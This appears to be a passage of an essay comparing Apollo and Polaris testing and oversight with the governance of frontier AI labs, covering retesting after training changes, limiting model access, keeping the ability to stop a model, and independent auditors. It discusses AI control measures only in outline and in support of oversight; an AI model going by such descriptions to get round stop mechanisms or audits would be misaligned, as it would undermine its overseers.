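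The best reply, from jhallard, is that labs are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. A lab that depends on 200 people who could quit is hard to control. If it comes to depend on 15 executives and many automated systems, the government can deal with it much as it deals with a defense contractor. On this view, officials who want control would do better to wait. But the argument leaves out a drawback of waiting. Once a lab no longer needs its researchers, they can no longer check a dangerous order by threatening to resign, whoever is in charge.

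### Testing and control of changes

Apollo's methods of testing software are more useful to an AI lab than its famous speed. From 1966 a control board had to approve every change to the flight programs, and the laboratory retested the whole program after even a small change. By Rankin's figures, releasing an unchanged program would have cost about 13 percent as much as writing it from scratch.

AI models need this kind of retesting at least as much. A lab changes a model's behavior by training it further, and it cannot be sure that nothing else will change. In jhallard's scenario, the lab similarly says that nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence relates to its training in good behavior. But retesting takes time, and a lab that leads its rivals by only a few weeks has a strong reason to cut it short. Apollo's programmers could not cut it short, because they had to finish each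 program months before launch.

Apollo's engineers also planned for failures they could not predict. The restart feature that rescued the Apollo 11 landing was included mainly to handle power failures. An AI lab could do the same by limiting what a model can reach and making sure that people can stop it, without predicting how it will go wrong. It could also have its staff rehearse emergencies, as Apollo's flight controllers did.

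A frontier AI lab can copy only some of what these programs did. Apollo's programmers could check a simulated landing against the laws of physics and read every line of a fairly small program. No complete list of right answers exists for a general-purpose AI model. Apollo's record was also far from perfect. For example, engineers knew about the radar fault behind Apollo 11's alarms before the flight, but nobody had fixed it.

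State control does not guarantee patience either. The Navy was in such a hurry to answer the Soviet Union that it sent Polaris on patrol long before the missile had a complete operational test. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a national project that began as a race with China might well reduce that time.

The Polaris office's independent analysis of Lockheed's test flights is one practice that an AI program could copy however fast it moved. The analysts reported to an office that controlled the money and could order design changes. The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord will not report to an office with those powers.
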